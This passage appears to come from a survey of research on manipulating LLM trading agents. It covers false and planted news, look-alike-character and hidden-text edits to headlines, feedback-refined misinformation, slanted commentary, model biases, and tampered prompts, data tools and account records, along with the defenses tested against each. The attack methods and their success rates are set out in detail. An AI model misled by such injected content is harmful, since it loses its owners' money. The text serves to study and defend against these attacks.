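Feng and colleagues built and tested a related limit. Their system picks 20 stocks a week from 100 large US companies. It first ranks them on data that outsiders can't easily alter, such as prices and financial statements, and then lets news adjust each stock's score within a fixed range. News can add a stock to the picks only if the stock already ranks in the top 30 on the trusted data, and can remove one of the top 10 only if a severe company filing or an abnormal price move supports the change. The system gives all news the same low level of trust, so it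 doesn't have to judge individual sources.

No attack exceeded the limit, but invented facts still got the target stock into the portfolio in 22.5% of attempts, and planted press releases did so in 31.5%. The attacks targeted stocks that were already close to selection, so these rates don't apply to the whole market. Restricting the news had no measurable downside for the system, because the news had not improved its weekly rankings. The restriction would do more harm to a fast trader who depends on news.

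Sales are harder to limit than purchases. *AllPath* (2026) describes a deployed trading agent whose software caps the value of each order and the number of trades per day, whatever the source of the news. The value caps never block closing an options position, because closing reduces risk and a cap could trap the owner in a losing position. This exception is reasonable, but a rule like it would let an agent sell everything on a false report of bad news. In Feng and colleagues' tests, attacks meant to push a stock out of the portfolio removed it or halved its weight 57% of the time.

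## Hidden edits to headlines and misinformation refined by feedback

The false headlines in Wang and Saxena's tests were ordinary sentences that a person watching the feed could have read and doubted. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) tested edits that a person would not see. They altered the headlines about one stock on one day and measured the effect on a trading account over 14 months.

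One kind of edit replaced letters in a company's name with characters from another alphabet that look the same on screen. The other added hidden words to a headline's web code, which a browser would not display but a program reading the code would pick up. The attacker works from outside the trading system and knows only that it reads headlines and trades the company's stock. The attacker could be a rogue editor or someone who tampers with headlines between the publisher and the trader.

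### A price forecast combined with a news score

The attack targets a system in which a language model scores the news and a fixed formula turns the scores into orders for ten large US stocks. The system is not quite an LLM trading agent, because the model never chooses a trade.

Each day, a neural network trained on prices from 2013 to 2023 forecasts the next day's price of each stock. The language model decides which stock each headline is about and scores the headline from −1 (bad news) to 1 (good news). Software averages the scores for each day and then over seven days, and combines the result with the forecast:

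$$\Sigma = w_p\,\Delta + w_n\,\bar{s}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the forecast percentage change in the price, $\bar{s}$ is the averaged news score, and the two weights add up to 1. The system buys if $\Sigma$ is above a set threshold, sells short if $\Sigma$ is below the negative of that threshold, and otherwise holds cash.

The simulated account started with $1 million and ran from February 2024 to April 2025. It gained 7.9% with the price forecast alone and 19.2% with news scores from FinBERT, a small language model from 2020 for classifying financial text.

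Look-alike letters stop the model from matching a headline to a stock, so the system ignores the news. Hidden words don't affect the match, but they make good news score as bad. Rizvani and colleagues show both effects on nine Nvidia headlines from 1 August 2024. The system matched eight of the original headlines to Nvidia, but none after the look-alike edit. The hidden words turned seven of the nine scores from positive to negative and lowered the other two, which were already negative.

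### The typical loss and the worst one

Rizvani and colleagues ran a separate backtest for each combination of stock, day and edit, about 8,000 in all, and compared each with the clean run.

| | Look-alike letters | Hidden words |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines misread | 99.1% not matched to the stock | 65.6% changed between good and bad |
| Average change in return | −3.67 points | −3.18 points |
| Worst change in return | −17.7 points | −17.7 points |

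The average losses come to about $37,000 and $32,000, and the worst to $177,000. In the worst case, the account would have gained 1.5% instead of 19.2%. That 17.7-point loss is over the full 14 months, although the paper's abstract calls it a loss of annual return.

One day of altered headlines can matter this much because it changes the account's shares and cash, which affect later trades. For the same reason, the worst case is a poor measure of the attack's strength. The worst result came from editing Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024, and the best, a gain of 4.6 points, came from applying the look-alike edit to Nvidia headlines the next day. Both dates fall in the first month of the test, so a small difference had the most time to grow. The two edits also produced the same loss on Tesla, although one removes good news and the other reverses it. The account probably missed the same trade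 in both cases, then traded differently for the next year, which produced the rest of the loss.

The average is more informative, but it lacks a control. If the clean run's trades happened to be lucky, almost any disturbance, even removing one random headline, would lower its return on average. Rizvani and colleagues did not test such a harmless change, so some of the 3.67 points may have little to do with the attack.

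They argue that the account's owners would not notice, because the account still makes money. Profit is a poor warning sign here, but the software could monitor other records. A drop from eight matched Nvidia headlines to none is easy to flag, though hidden words would not cause such a drop.

### Which models recognized the edits

Rizvani and colleagues repeated the tests with other models in July and August 2025. Their abstract gives a total of nine models, but the results cover ten.

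| Model | Headlines matched, clean | Matched with look-alike letters | Scores reversed by hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.7% | 88.4% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 94.5% | 50.0% | 43% |
| o3 Pro | 95.0% | 46.4% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 36.0% | 45% |
| 4o-mini-high | 94.4% | 35.7% | 81% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.4% | 14.1% | 46% |
| FinGPT | 93.2% | 12.8% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.3% | 12.1% | 86% |
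| FinLLaMA | 90.9% | 11.2% | 85% |
| FinBERT | 90.0% | 0.9% | 66% |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 usually recovered the company's name, but o3 Pro failed on more than half of the edited headlines, so reasoning alone does not explain the difference. The three models made for finance were among the worst. Hidden words also raised o3's stated confidence by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. A rule that ignores low-confidence scores would therefore help little.

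The financial results for the other models are less reliable. For nine of the ten models, the reported share of days on which look-alike letters affected trading equals the drop in matching accuracy to one decimal place. The two numbers should differ because a day can have several headlines, so the study may have derived one from the other. The o3 account's 16.8% gain without an attack is also weak evidence for Rizvani and colleagues' suggestion that robust models earn less. Without an attack, the returns of all ten accounts lie within 4.3 points of each other, which is less than the average gap Wang found between repeated runs of a single model.

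Newer models have since replaced all of these. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that most popular chatbots can recognize look-alike characters but still fail on some of them.

### Whether real systems are exposed

To check whether the scenario was realistic, Rizvani and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 83 finance professionals, and 27 responded. About 70% said that using AI for news-driven trading was at least somewhat common in their industry, and 24 of the 27 thought it somewhat or very realistic that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade. The question covered manipulated news in general, so the answers do not show that practitioners expect invisible edits. Sixteen respondents said that data providers such as Bloomberg prepare their news. Rizvani and colleagues consider tampering inside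 a provider very unlikely, but a provider could still pass on a headline altered at the source.

The software check is stronger evidence. Rizvani and colleagues examined four common programs for collecting web text and three trading platforms. None converted look-alike characters by default, and only one removed some of the hidden text. The researchers reported the problem to the platforms' maintainers in September 2025.

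### Cleaning the text before the model reads it

Text normalization uses ordinary software to convert text to a standard form before it reaches the model. Rizvani and colleagues wrote a small program that replaces look-alike characters with the usual letters. It undid every look-alike edit and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. But they made it by reversing the list of substitutions they had used in the attack, so the test doesn't show whether it would work on other substitutions.

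A broader cleaner needs several steps. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a system for detecting AI-written text, uses a table to replace look-alike characters from several alphabets, standardizes punctuation and accents, and removes invisible formatting characters. It needs the table because Unicode, the system that assigns a number to every character, treats look-alikes from different alphabets as different letters, so its standard conversion rules don't replace them. Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025), in *The Lies Characters Tell*, point out that a fixed table becomes outdated as Unicode grows, so they tried language models as cleaners instead.

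Cleaning can also damage genuine news, because some symbols that resemble letters have ordinary uses in headlines. No single rule removes all hidden text, because web pages can hide it in many ways. Rizvani and colleagues therefore recommend that news vendors store each headline's raw code, displayed text, source and retrieval time. A reviewer could then compare the raw code with the displayed text after a suspicious trade.

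Cleaning works on hidden edits because the correct text is still there to recover. Let $v(x)$ be the text that a person sees when looking at headline $x$. A hidden edit turns $x$ into $x'$ but leaves the visible text unchanged:

$$v(x') = v(x).$$

A cleaner that gives the model only the visible text therefore restores the original headline. But even a perfect cleaner passes on a plainly worded lie, because the visible text is itself false. In *Adversarial Text Normalization*, Bitton, Evtimov and Pavlova likewise recommend normalization against changes to characters and consider retraining the model better suited to changes of meaning.

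### Misinformation that adapts to the agent

In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a program that changes the meaning of real financial news through small edits, for example to a figure, a stated cause or the tone. The program keeps versions that stay close to the original and evade an automatic detector. It also records which kinds of edit have changed the trading agent's decisions and favors them later.

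The program also tries to induce five biases known from human investors:

- overconfidence, or too much certainty in one's own judgment
- loss aversion, which gives losses more weight than equal gains
- anchoring, or relying too heavily on the first number seen
- herding, or following what most others seem to be doing
- confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that supports an existing view

These biases go into the agent's own instructions, which someone who can only post news cannot edit. The full attack therefore requires more access than its description as misinformation suggests.

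The test agent traded Bitcoin for 60 days, from 1 March to 29 April 2023. Once a day, it retrieved news and notes from its memory and chose to buy, sell or hold. Liu and colleagues do not name the agent's language model. They added altered news every day, and 69% of the news items the agent retrieved were altered. Ren and colleagues describe the 69% as the share of fake items that reached the agent's decision, but Liu and colleagues' formula divides by all retrieved items.

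An attack counted as successful if the day's decision differed in any direction from the decision in the clean run. The full program changed 16 of 60 decisions (26.67%). Liu and colleagues compared it with three general-purpose methods and with versions of the program that each lacked one component.

| Condition | Retrieved items altered | Decisions changed | Account's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | None | None | +23.5% |
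| LIFE, a method for writing fake news | 73% | 9 of 60 | +39.9% |
| Pliny, a general jailbreak prompt | 35% | 10 of 60 | +52.7% |
| AutoRedTeamer, a general attack generator | 44% | 13 of 60 | +44.2% |
| AutoRedTrader | 69% | 16 of 60 | +22.3% |
| AutoRedTrader without feedback | 64% | 13 of 60 | +40.1% |
| AutoRedTrader without biases | 63% | 14 of 60 | +39.4% |

Feedback accounts for three extra decisions and the biases for two, too few to show that either helps. The days are not independent, because the agent remembers earlier news and its own earlier decisions, but even if they were, the 95% interval around 16 out of 60 would run from about 17% to 39%.

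The test also has no null control. If the agent was as unstable as the least consistent frontier models that Ren and colleagues describe, a second clean run could have produced 16 changes. The test period, spring 2023, is also a problem because it falls within the training data of nearly any model in use in 2026.

Over 60 days, a few changed trades can move the return a long way in either direction, so a small difference is weak evidence of harm. Liu and colleagues treat the slightly lower return, 22.3% against 23.5%, as supporting evidence. But the three general-purpose methods raised the return by 16 to 29 points, which by the same reasoning would suggest that fake news improves Bitcoin trading.

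### Checking the news against past prices

The tested defense gives the agent a summary of recent prices, volatility and trends, along with similar past periods and what followed them. The agent can then check whether a story fits the market. With the summary, the attack changed 11 decisions instead of 16.

The reason is unclear, but the agent may have read fewer altered items, since their share of the items retrieved also fell, from 69% to 42%. Liu and colleagues report only one clean run, which did not include the price summary. If they used that run as the baseline here too, the summary itself could have caused some of the 11 changes.

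Past prices are also of limited use for checking news of a sudden event, because real surprises conflict with the recent trend too. In Wang and Saxena's tests, including real indicators in the prompt did not stop specific false claims from overturning planned purchases. A price summary is likely to be more useful against invented claims about the market's mood or direction. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often the summary made the agent ignore real surprises.

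Models are poor at spotting these edits when they see only the edited text. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, made small changes to financial news and asked 14 models whether single paragraphs were true or false. Without examples to learn from, the best model was right 53.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. When the models also saw the original and were asked what kind of change had been made, accuracy was 85% to 97%. The scores are not directly comparable because the questions differ, but they suggest that an agent would do better to fetch the story from its original publisher. This would expose an altered copy, but not an invented story, which has no original.

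Hoang and Nguyen (2026), in *Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task*, raised accuracy on single paragraphs to about 96% by training models on examples from the same benchmark. Even a model with half a billion parameters reached 96% in their development tests. A model that small is unlikely to know the facts behind the stories, and may have learned to recognize the wording of the edited paragraphs, since GPT-4.1 wrote all of them. The fakes that the trained detectors missed were concentrated in stories for which neither the real nor the fake version was in the training data. Hoang and Nguyen note that if only a number changes, the wording may contain no clue.

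### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

The percentages in these studies look comparable but count different events.

| Study | Rate | What counts as a success | What the attacker altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rizvani and colleagues, look-alike letters | 99.1% | The model fails to match a headline to its stock | One stock's headlines for one day |
| Rizvani and colleagues, hidden words | 65.6% | A news score changes between good and bad | One stock's headlines for one day |
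| Liu and colleagues | 26.7% | The day's action differs from the clean run | News every day for 60 days, and the agent's instructions |
| Wang and Saxena | 61.7% | The action or number of shares differs from the clean decision | One item in the prompt |

Only the last two rates measure trading decisions, and they start from different points. Wang and Saxena put the false item directly in the prompt, whereas Liu and colleagues' agent first had to retrieve it. For a single item,

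$$P(\text{decision changes}) = P(\text{item retrieved}) \times P(\text{decision changes} \mid \text{item retrieved}),$$

if an item that the agent never retrieves has no effect. Wang and Saxena measure only the second factor. An item that changes 60% of decisions once the agent reads it would change 30% overall if the agent retrieved it half the time.

The choice of measure matters even within one study. Rizvani and colleagues could report that the look-alike edit made FinBERT misread 99% of headlines, changed the decision on 100% of attacked days, or caused an average loss of 3.67 points.

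Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that this problem is general in security tests of AI, where many conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on success rates that do not measure the same thing. Wang and Saxena invite such a conclusion when they mention the 26.67% and then note that two of their own items, written once without feedback, succeeded on all 15 stocks. A test of whether refined misinformation works better than a plain lie would need to give both to the same agent on the same days, apply one definition of success, and repeat the run without misinformation to see how often the decisions change anyway.

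## Slanted commentary and the preferences models already have

A report can mislead an agent even if every fact in it is true. "The fund fell 15% from its peak" and "the fund kept 85% of its peak value" describe the same account, but the first sounds worse. Let $\tilde{x}$ be a rewrite of the text $x$ that keeps every fact relevant to the trade and changes only the wording, order or emphasis. Biased framing has worked when

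$$\pi(m, \tilde{x}) \neq \pi(m, x),$$

where $m$ is again the market snapshot. Fact-checking can't reveal the problem, because the facts are right. But an operator can test for it without knowing anything about the company, by giving the agent both versions and comparing its decisions.

### Traders who all read the same commentary

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, built a simulated market for a single asset. Its true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 in round 33 and drops to 90 in round 66 of 100. Some of the traders are LLMs, and the rest are noise traders, which buy and sell at random. Each LLM trader sees the price, its recent history, its own cash and holdings, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value. After each round, the price moves with the balance of orders:

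$$P_t = P_{t-1} + \delta\,\frac{\text{net}_t}{N},$$

where $\text{net}_t$ is the number of shares bought minus the number sold, $N$ is the number of traders, and $\delta$ sets how strongly orders move the price. The main measure is tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value.

Without misleading commentary, the LLM traders made prices more accurate. They bought when the price was below the estimate and sold when it was above, and the tracking error fell as they replaced noise traders. With only LLM traders in the market, the error was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini's error was lowest because it placed the largest orders for a given mispricing.

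Ross and colleagues then added eight pieces of commentary to every LLM trader's prompt in every round. In the neutral version, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions. In the misleading version, all eight claimed that the displayed estimate was 25% to 30% too high and told the traders to use a lower figure.

Every order moved the price toward the true value when the commentary was neutral, but when it was misleading, the share that did so fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. The tracking error under misleading commentary grew with the share of LLM traders, and in a market of only LLM traders it was five to seven times the error with noise traders alone.

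Agents that trade consistently on a false value can still be right in about 50% of their trades, so percentages near 50% do not mean that they traded at random. Suppose they all accept a value 27.5% below the true one. If the true value is 100, they push the price down to about 72.5, and around that level they buy about as often as they sell. Because the price is then below the true value, every purchase counts as right and every sale as wrong.

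The neutral commentary is a valuable control because it adds the same number of comments, so the extra text alone cannot explain the damage. But the misleading version combines framing with a false claim and an instruction, so its effect cannot be attributed to framing alone. A cleaner test would use true but one-sided comments with no instruction. The traders also had little to check the comments against, since their main evidence of the asset's value was the estimate that the comments criticized. The result is therefore better evidence of how far a trusted feed can move a simulated market than of how well the models judge commentary.

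### Do more capable models act more alike?

In a separate experiment, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's trades that the gap explained, then compared the remainders across the 21 pairs of models. The remainders were more similar when the two models scored higher on tests of general ability. Having the same provider made no significant difference.

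If each model's leftover has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between two models is $\rho$, the variance of the average over $N$ models is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{r}) = \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2.$$

The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for one model and 0.010 for the second term, so averaging over more such models would remove at most about half the variance.

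The statistics overstate the evidence that ability causes the similarity. Each of the seven models appears in six pairs, so the 21 pairs are not independent. The leftovers also include responses to the trend and to the analysts' views, and models that read these correctly should respond similarly. Greater similarity may therefore come from correct readings as well as shared errors.

The market simulation cannot answer this question because each run used copies of a single model. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, sent the largest share of its orders in the wrong direction, but three models are too few to establish a trend. Similar decisions can still matter for crashes. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found that three 2026 models from different companies all sold their whole position in response to the same headline.

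Evidence on whether models follow other people's opinions is mixed. *Fin-Bias* (2026) placed analysts' ratings, some of them fake, inside long company reports. Models agreed with a rating much more often when the report contained it, and larger models were not reliably more independent. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a study by Federal Reserve economists, repeated classic herding experiments with language models and found that the models decided more rationally than people. The two results need not conflict, because a model might resist copying other traders and still trust an analyst's rating.

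### Following a mandate or being biased by it

Text from the operator is supposed to change what an agent does. In Lopez-Lira's simulation, the system prompt alone determined whether a GPT-4o agent traded as a value investor, a momentum trader or a market maker, which earns money from the difference between its buying and selling prices. Lopez-Lira varied the share price from 0.1 to 3.5 times the share's value and kept the other market data the same. Value investors tended to buy below the share's value and sell above it, while momentum traders responded less to the value and more to the recent trend.

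These agents made different decisions from the same data, but that was not bias, because the operator had asked for different strategies. A mandate would bias an agent if it also changed a belief that it should not affect. In Lopez-Lira's market, a share paid an expected dividend of $1.40 per round and the interest rate was 5%, so its value was

$$\frac{1.40}{0.05} = \$28.$$

A momentum trader can buy a share at $35 because the price is rising and still report that it is worth $28. If the instruction to follow trends made the agent report a value of $40, the instruction would have distorted the agent's judgment as well as directed its trades.

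One of Lopez-Lira's results may partly reflect this distortion. When the price started at $14, it rose toward $28 over 15 rounds. When it started at $56, it stayed far above $28, and many agents kept valuing the share well above that level. Two of the eight agents had instructions to be optimistic, which could explain part of the difference. High valuations from the other six would be harder to justify, because their prompts gave the dividend and the interest rate. Replacing the two optimists with pessimists would help separate the effect of the instructions from that of the high starting price.

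The distinction also applies to the misleading commentary in Ross and colleagues' market. It contained an instruction, but the agents received it as market commentary rather than as a mandate from their operator, so an agent that follows such an instruction lets an outsider choose its strategy.

### Leanings from training

A model can favor one side even when its instructions and evidence are balanced. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 427 stocks that had been in the S&P 500 for five years. For each stock, a separate model invented four arguments for buying and four for selling, each predicting a 5% price move. Six models were then given equal numbers of buy and sell arguments and had to choose whether to buy or sell. Each model decided ten times per stock, with the arguments reshuffled each time.

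The preference score for a stock is

$$\frac{|N_{\text{buy}} - N_{\text{sell}}|}{10},$$

where the two counts are the numbers of buy and sell decisions. A score of 1 means that the model made the same choice every time.

| Model | Sector with the highest score | Score, largest quarter of companies | Score, smallest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | Energy | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Technology | 0.86 | 0.67 |
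| Qwen3-235B | Utilities | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Energy | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 24B | Basic materials | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | Energy | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the models favor large companies. The score alone cannot show this because it ignores direction. A model that always sells a stock and a model that always buys it both score 1. The table shows that models were more consistent about large companies, perhaps because their training data included more about those companies. Random choices would score about 0.25 on average over ten decisions, so the lower scores in the table represent fairly weak preferences.

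The results also don't support a general preference for technology stocks, since technology came first for only one of the six models. Four models had a statistically significant gap between their highest and lowest sectors. But comparing the two extremes of 11 sectors makes a significant result more likely, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

The best-supported preference is for contrarian strategies over trend-following ones. Lee and colleagues gave models arguments that a trend would continue alongside arguments that it would reverse. Each view supported buying in half the cases and selling in the other half. All six models chose the contrarian side more often, four of them by a statistically significant margin. This could matter to an operator who wants a trend-following agent, but the models weren't told to follow any strategy, so the test doesn't show whether the preference would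 persist under explicit instructions. Lopez-Lira's results suggest that clear instructions would often override it.

Lee and colleagues then strengthened the evidence against each model's preferred choice. When the models saw only opposing arguments, they almost always reversed their decisions. When they saw arguments on both sides, they reversed much less often, even though most of the arguments were opposing. In a test of the contrarian leaning, the predicted moves were 15% in the opposing arguments and 5% in the supporting ones, and most models still reversed less than 60% of the time.

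Some of this resistance could be reasonable, because the opposing arguments were invented and a model may have enough information about a large company to discount them. But the supporting arguments were also invented, so this does not explain why a few of them had so much influence. Lee and colleagues add that the method suits reasoning models poorly, because such models can compare the stated percentages. The results therefore may not apply to the newest models.

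A product's name can also affect a model's choice. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) found that seven models consistently favored certain products, such as Apple stock. However, a real company's name carries information about the company, so the preference may have some basis.

Memecoins, cryptocurrencies built around jokes, allow a cleaner test because they have no earnings or business behind them. In *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe MEMEbench, a benchmark that rebuilt situations from a live memecoin market and rotated 383 ticker names across the same market statistics in 18,560 model calls. The models chose coins with animal names more often than others, and the pattern was similar for Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen. Barton and colleagues do not report how much more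 often, so the effect on a trading account is unknown.

Preferring animal names may be reasonable, since a memecoin's price depends on its popularity and some of the best-known memecoins have dogs as mascots. The models' explanations are a bigger problem, because they cited market data for choices that the name had influenced. A reviewer who read only the explanations would not find the bias. Rotating the names reveals the bias because the market data stay the same.

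### Gains, losses and anchors

People choose differently depending on whether the same outcome is described as a gain or a loss. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 240 decisions in finance, health care, law and careers. One version of each question gave the chance of success, such as 60%, and another gave the chance of not succeeding, such as 40%. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain.

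| Model | Answer differed between the two wordings |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% |
| **All seven** | **32.4%** |

In a follow-up on three of the models, switching between the two wordings changed the answer far more often than rerunning the same wording did, so ordinary variation between runs does not explain the effect.

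Only 0.6% of cases flipped directly between yes and no. The most common change was from uncertain to no under the loss wording, which would not affect a trading agent that buys only on a yes. Another 10% of cases went from yes to uncertain, which would cancel a purchase. Even if all the less common changes also affected purchases, the wording would have changed at most 13% of such an agent's buying decisions. These rates cover all four fields, so they are only a rough guide to trading.

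*Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026), from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, describes an experiment that used purely financial information. Nine OpenAI models each received 900 prompts covering ten investment scenarios. Presenting the same figures positively or negatively changed the models' evaluations. The effect was strongest and most consistent for drawdowns and client retention. A daily summary that describes a drawdown as a loss one day and as preserved value the next could therefore change an agent's evaluation of the same portfolio, even if nobody intended to manipulate the agent.

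Extra information does not reliably stop wording from affecting models' choices. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) let models open up to four cards of background information before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. Most models still chose differently depending on the wording, and two still had gaps of 28 to 66 percentage points between wordings. The paper also cites Ge and colleagues' 2026 finding that reasoning models are largely insensitive to such wording. Zhang and colleagues' results for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reasoning models, suggest that this does not hold for every kind of question.

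Models can also anchor on an irrelevant number, such as an old price target. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) tested six open-source models and found that most results shifted toward the anchor, by amounts that varied widely between models. The evidence on stronger models conflicts. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites two 2025 studies, one of them on price negotiations, in which reasoning models were less prone to anchoring. It also cites a 2026 study in which anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models, even when they were instructed to ignore the number. None of this work measures trades, so it is unclear how much anchoring would cost a trading agent.

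Editorial framing designed to persuade can strongly influence shopping assistants. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* introduces FramingBench, which applies 19 techniques from advertising and communication research to product comparisons without changing the specifications. One technique put a chosen product first in 76% of cases. Defenses against prompt injection were largely ineffective against this framing, as they were against false headlines.

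### Which remedies work

Researchers have tested some of the common remedies, but others remain only advice or a way of running experiments.

| Remedy | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Present the positive and negative sides together | Tested by the CFA Institute | The largest reduction in framing bias |
| Have a second model find and rewrite slanted prompts | Tested by the CFA Institute | Reduced bias in most tests, but did not beat a person |
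| Put probabilities in one standard form | Tested by Zhang and colleagues | Changed answers fell from 34.2% to 6.7% |
| Define framing bias in the prompt | Tested by the CFA Institute | Little effect |
| Swap the order of the evidence | Used by Lee and colleagues as a control | Benefit not measured |
| Mask company names and dates | Recommended by the CFA Institute | None reported |
| Repeat the run | Used to measure bias | Does not remove a steady bias |

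The second model can detect and correct a one-sided presentation because one-sidedness, unlike falsehood, is visible in the text. The CFA Institute still advises firms to verify the model's judgments.

Software can do part of this work without a model. If a data feed always gives both the chance of success and the chance of failure, or always reports a drawdown in the same words, the framing cannot vary from day to day. That format could still consistently favor one side, so the operator should test it before adopting it.

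A model can favor buying or selling even when the evidence in its context is balanced. When Lee and colleagues gave models equal arguments for each, several still made the same choice almost every time. Slanted context and a model's existing preferences need separate tests. The first can be tested by changing the wording while keeping the company the same, and the second by changing the company's name while keeping the evidence the same.

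Changing the order of evidence deserves more testing as a remedy, since Barton and colleagues found that moving one sentence about fees to the top of a prompt raised the share of reasoning that mentioned fees from 3% to 74%. An operator could run each decision with the evidence in both orders and trade only if the answers agree. This would double the cost and make the agent hold more often. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a similar check, using gain wording in one run and loss wording in the other, would produce different answers in about a third of cases.

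Repeating the same prompt and following the majority answer can make a framing effect larger. Suppose an agent buys 60% of the time under positive wording and 30% of the time under negative wording. If the operator runs it 11 times and follows the majority, it buys about 75% of the time under positive wording and 8% under negative wording. The vote reduces random variation within each wording, but the gap between the wordings grows from 30 to 67 percentage points. Repeated runs reduce the framing effect only if they also vary the wording.

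Masking would be easy for memecoins, because software can replace each ticker with a neutral code and then restore the real ticker in the agent's order. Masking is harder for companies, because models can often guess the hidden names. An agent that cannot identify the company would also lose useful knowledge, such as which news stories concern the company's competitors.

The CFA Institute also recommends comparing models from different providers. This should help with biases that differ between models, such as a preferred sector. It would help less with the contrarian bias or the preference for animal names, which appeared in models from several companies.

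## Altered instructions, data tools and account records

Errors in an agent's instructions, data tools or account records can cause losses even if every headline is true and fairly worded. TradeTrap, a test framework that Yan and colleagues published in December 2025, altered these components one at a time and replayed a month of trading.

These attacks need more access than a social media account provides. The attacker has to edit the agent's prompt, take over a server that supplies its data, or write to its files. Na and colleagues criticize TradeTrap for presuming such access, and they are right that its results are weak evidence of what an outsider could do. But a software fault can also produce a false account record without an attacker.

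### Two designs and one change at a time

An adaptive agent chooses its own tools. TradeTrap's example is the agent from *AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which starts with current prices, its own holdings and a list of tools. It then decides whether to search the web, read a file, run a calculation or trade, and receives the result of each step before choosing the next.

In a procedural agent, the model completes a set of stages in a fixed order. In ValueCell, the system that Yan and colleagues used, one prompt has the model produce a trading signal for each stock, and another has it combine the signals into a portfolio.

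Each agent traded about 100 NASDAQ stocks for one month, starting with $5,000 and paying no fees. Every altered run changed one component and kept the rest of the system the same.

| What changed | Adaptive agent's return | Procedural agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| Real news replaced with fake news | 11.59% → 5.26% | 5.83% with fake news |
| Instructions inverted | 7.81% → 0.89% | 0.91% → 0.57% |
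| False trades added to the position record | 7.81% → 1.88% | 0.99% → −0.17% |
| Current holdings misreported | 7.81% → 9.83% | 0.91% → −61.02% |

Yan and colleagues also annualize these returns, using

$$R_{\text{annual}} = (1+R)^{252/T} - 1,$$

where $R$ is the return over the test and $T$ is its length in trading days. For a one-month test the exponent is about 12, so the formula assumes that the month repeats 12 times. The adaptive agent's 7.81% becomes 149.64% and its 0.89% becomes 11.35%. A gap of 7 percentage points turns into one of 138, with no more evidence behind it.

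The monthly returns are noisy too. The tables give one figure per condition, with no spread across repeated runs. Repeated runs should differ by less over a month than the 5.2 points in Wang's longer backtests, but some differences between conditions are also small, such as the procedural agent's drop from 0.91% to 0.57%, which is worth $17. Large changes in behavior, such as the number of trades or the size of a position, are better evidence that an alteration mattered.

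### Fake news and inverted instructions

With fake news, the adaptive agent's return was 6.3 percentage points lower than with real news, but only about 2.5 points lower than the 7.81% used as the clean result in the other tests.

The procedural agent's result is harder to interpret. Yan and colleagues describe its 5.83% return under fake news as close to its clean result, but their other tables list the clean return as 0.91% or 0.99%. The news test may have used a different clean run. If not, fake news raised this agent's return about sixfold, a large effect even though it was profitable.

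Yan and colleagues inverted the instructions by reversing the cues about direction and preference in the prompts, while keeping the format, data and trading software the same. The adaptive agent has a single system prompt that covers its goals, reasoning steps and tool use. The procedural agent has a separate prompt for each of its two stages, and the researchers inverted both.

The adaptive agent's trades rose from 47 to 391, or from about two a day to about 19. At one point, a single stock made up nearly all of its portfolio, compared with a peak of 39% in the clean run. Its maximum drawdown rose from 2.3% to 8.1%. The procedural agent traded about as often as before, and its largest position was slightly smaller.

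Trading was free in these runs, so the results understate the damage. With a $1 fee per trade, the clean run would have gained about 6.9% and the inverted run would have lost about 6.9%.

An agent that follows inverted instructions is still doing what its prompt tells it, so a more obedient model would not help. Protection has to come from controlling who can edit the prompt and from hard limits on the number of trades and the size of a position.

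Instructions can also go wrong without an attacker. *AllPath* describes a strategy file for Nvidia that allowed further purchases only while the position's weight was below 12, meaning 12%. The file's target weight was a decimal, with 0.2 standing for 20%. No weight on that scale can reach 12, so the limit never applied. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5 for its nightly reviews, found the error in August 2026, and its operator approved the correction.

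### Three days of false prices

In another test, a compromised data tool gave the adaptive agent false prices. On 22 October 2025, the tool showed Microsoft at $200 and Apple at $100, falls of about 60%. The agent treated the crash as a discount and spent $1,900 of its $2,639 in cash on five Microsoft shares and nine Apple shares.

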